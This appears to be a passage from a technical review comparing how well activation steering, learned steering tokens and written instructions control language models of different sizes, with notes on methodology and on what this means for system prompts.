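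Changing only the outcome measure made the apparent growth statistically insignificant. With the vector still unscaled and the layer still fixed, comparing the target's words against the control's gave a slope of 0.22, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.62. The interval only just includes zero, so this is weak evidence that the original growth came entirely from the method. Unscaled strengths can produce a false decline as easily as a false rise, so there is also reason for caution about the Llama 2 study in which steering worked less well in larger models.

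### Strength grids and numerical precision

Tuning can find a good strength only if the grid of strengths tested includes one. The Qwen3 grid ran from 25% to 400% of the activations' length. In the Llama example, the text had already collapsed at 35%. The useful range varies by concept and model, but the outcome measure in the Qwen3 study doesn't account for whether the text still makes sense. Tuning may therefore have selected strengths that favour the target words but make the text less readable.

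The researchers tested models with 24 billion parameters or more on a coarser grid of two layers and three strengths. Qwen3-32B had an effect of 4.9 on that grid, compared with 13.1 for Qwen3-14B on the full grid. The researchers left Qwen3-32B out of their trend because the grids differ, so its lower result does not show that steerability falls with size.

Numerical precision could also have caused the drop. To fit large models into memory, researchers often store each parameter in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, which rounds the values. The researchers ran Qwen3-32B at both 16 and 8 bits and measured effects of 4.9 and 4.3, with overlapping intervals, so rounding to 8 bits is unlikely to explain the low figure. They did not run this check on the 4-bit versions they used for the models with 70 and 72 billion parameters.

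Differences between families were larger than any trend within Qwen3. At about 4 billion parameters, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini had an effect of 29.4, over four times that of Qwen3-4B.

### Whole replies in OLMo 2

*Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* tested steering on the more demanding task of producing examples of bad responses for training safety detectors. The replies therefore had to show the target fault, make sense and differ from one another. The researchers steered OLMo 2 toward four faults: toxicity, sycophancy, hallucination and unfaithfulness to a supplied text. For each fault they calculated vectors in four ways from 128 pairs of examples, which gave 16 set-ups. Each model then wrote replies of up to 256 tokens to 100 prompts at each of ten strengths.

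A language model graded success, a second model scored coherence, and a formula measured the variety of the vocabulary. After putting the three scores on a common scale from 0 to 1, the researchers combined them with the harmonic mean:

$$H = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{s} + \frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{v}}$$

where $s$ is success, $c$ is coherence and $v$ is variety. One low score pulls this mean down sharply. Replies that score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 get 0.25, while replies that score 0.5 on all three get 0.5. A model that reacts strongly to a vector but repeats itself can therefore do worse than one that reacts moderately. In Billa's test the first model would look more steerable.

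The 7-billion-parameter model had the better combined score in 14 of the 16 set-ups. Its lead was statistically significant in 8, and the larger model had a significant lead in 2. The smaller model also had higher average success before coherence and variety were included in the score, so the choice of outcome does not fully explain its lead.

The strengths are a more likely problem. The researchers steered both models at the same ten strengths at every layer, without adjusting for the size of their activations, and pooled all ten in the comparison. If steering the larger model worked best outside that range, or in a narrower part of it, its average would be lower even if its best result was as good as the smaller model's. Some of the strengths appear to have been too weak. When the researchers steered the 7-billion-parameter model toward hallucination, the correlation between strength and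 success was 0.77 for ordinary difference vectors but only 0.14 for vectors scaled to length 1.

The 16 set-ups also share four faults and one pair of models, so they are far from 16 independent tests of size. The paper limits its finding to OLMo 2.

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) tested more models and found the opposite. They steered the topic, sentiment, toxicity and reading difficulty of summaries written by 13 Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They report that steering was more effective in larger models, which also stayed coherent at strengths that ruined smaller models' summaries. Braun et al. didn't scale the strengths to the activations either, so the larger models may have stayed coherent because the steering was weaker relative to their activations. But that would not explain why steering also had more effect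 on them.

### Learned steering tokens and written instructions

Steering tokens work differently from activation steering, despite the similar name. A language model first converts each token of its input into a list of numbers, called an embedding. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* introduces a new embedding, the steering token, that represents a behaviour instead of a word. The researchers append it to the user's question, and the model processes it like any other input. They add nothing to the activations at a later layer, so they don't have to choose a layer or strength.

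To create a token for "answer in Spanish", the researchers kept the model's parameters fixed and adjusted only the new token's embedding until the model's output with the token closely matched its output with the written instruction. They then trained another token, to act as "and", on pairs of behaviours, and tested whether the model could combine three, such as a language, a length and a style of capitalisation.

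| Qwen3, share of replies with all three behaviours | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering tokens, new combinations | 60.7% | 59.5% | 68.0% |
| Written instructions, new combinations | 55.6% | 52.1% | 61.4% |
| Tokens and instructions together, new combinations | 58.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Written instructions, familiar combinations | 88.2% | 82.9% | 88.2% |

"New" combinations include at least one behaviour that the researchers left out when they trained the "and" token. This should not affect written instructions, so their lower scores in the second row just mean that the new combinations were harder.

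Steering tokens improved by 8.5 points and written instructions by 9.3 when the model grew from 8 to 14 billion parameters. In logits, the gains were nearly equal, at 0.37 and 0.38. Steering tokens outperformed written instructions at both sizes.

Both methods did slightly worse at 8 billion parameters than at 4 billion, so the gain from 8 to 14 billion looks less like a steady effect of size. On the familiar combinations, written instructions worked exactly as well at 4 billion as at 14 billion. Part of the gain may therefore reflect a weak result for the 8-billion-parameter model.

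### Implications for system prompts

A model has to interpret its system prompt and apply it, often many messages later. An experimenter adds a steering vector to the model's activations at every new token, so the model doesn't have to interpret or remember it. A model could therefore respond strongly to steering vectors and still ignore its system prompt. None of the three within-family studies compared the two methods across sizes.

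Braun and colleagues compared steering vectors with written prompts. In Llama 3 1B, an encouraging prompt raised the average sentiment score of news summaries from −0.08 to 0.27, while a strong vector raised it to 0.79. In larger models the two methods were about equally effective, because prompting improved more with size than steering did. If this holds more widely, studies of activation steering will tend to understate how much size improves prompting.

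Vectors and prompts also suit different kinds of rule. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* tested the two methods on broad goals, such as expressing independence, and on exact wording, such as using the word "self-authored". It tuned the strength of each vector on separate data. For personality concepts in Gemma-2-9B, simple difference vectors scored 3.16 out of 4 on broad goals but 0.05 on exact wording, while written prompts scored 2.57 on broad goals and 2.87 on exact wording. Vectors from a more elaborate training method reached 2.34 on exact wording, so vectors do not always fail at it. In the steering-token study, difference vectors achieved all three behaviours in fewer than 1% of replies from Qwen3-8B.

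For the school's maths tutor, a vector might therefore encourage a questioning style but would be a poor way to enforce the fifty-word limit. A trend in how well vectors work across model sizes is weak evidence of whether larger models are easier to hold to that limit.

The Qwen3 results for written instructions are more relevant to the developer's problem. They suggest that a 14-billion-parameter model may combine several instructions it has just been given better than an 8-billion-parameter one. But the researchers placed the instructions after the user's question and scored a single reply. They did not test whether the larger model would keep following the same instructions in a system prompt after thirty messages, or when a user asks for something else.
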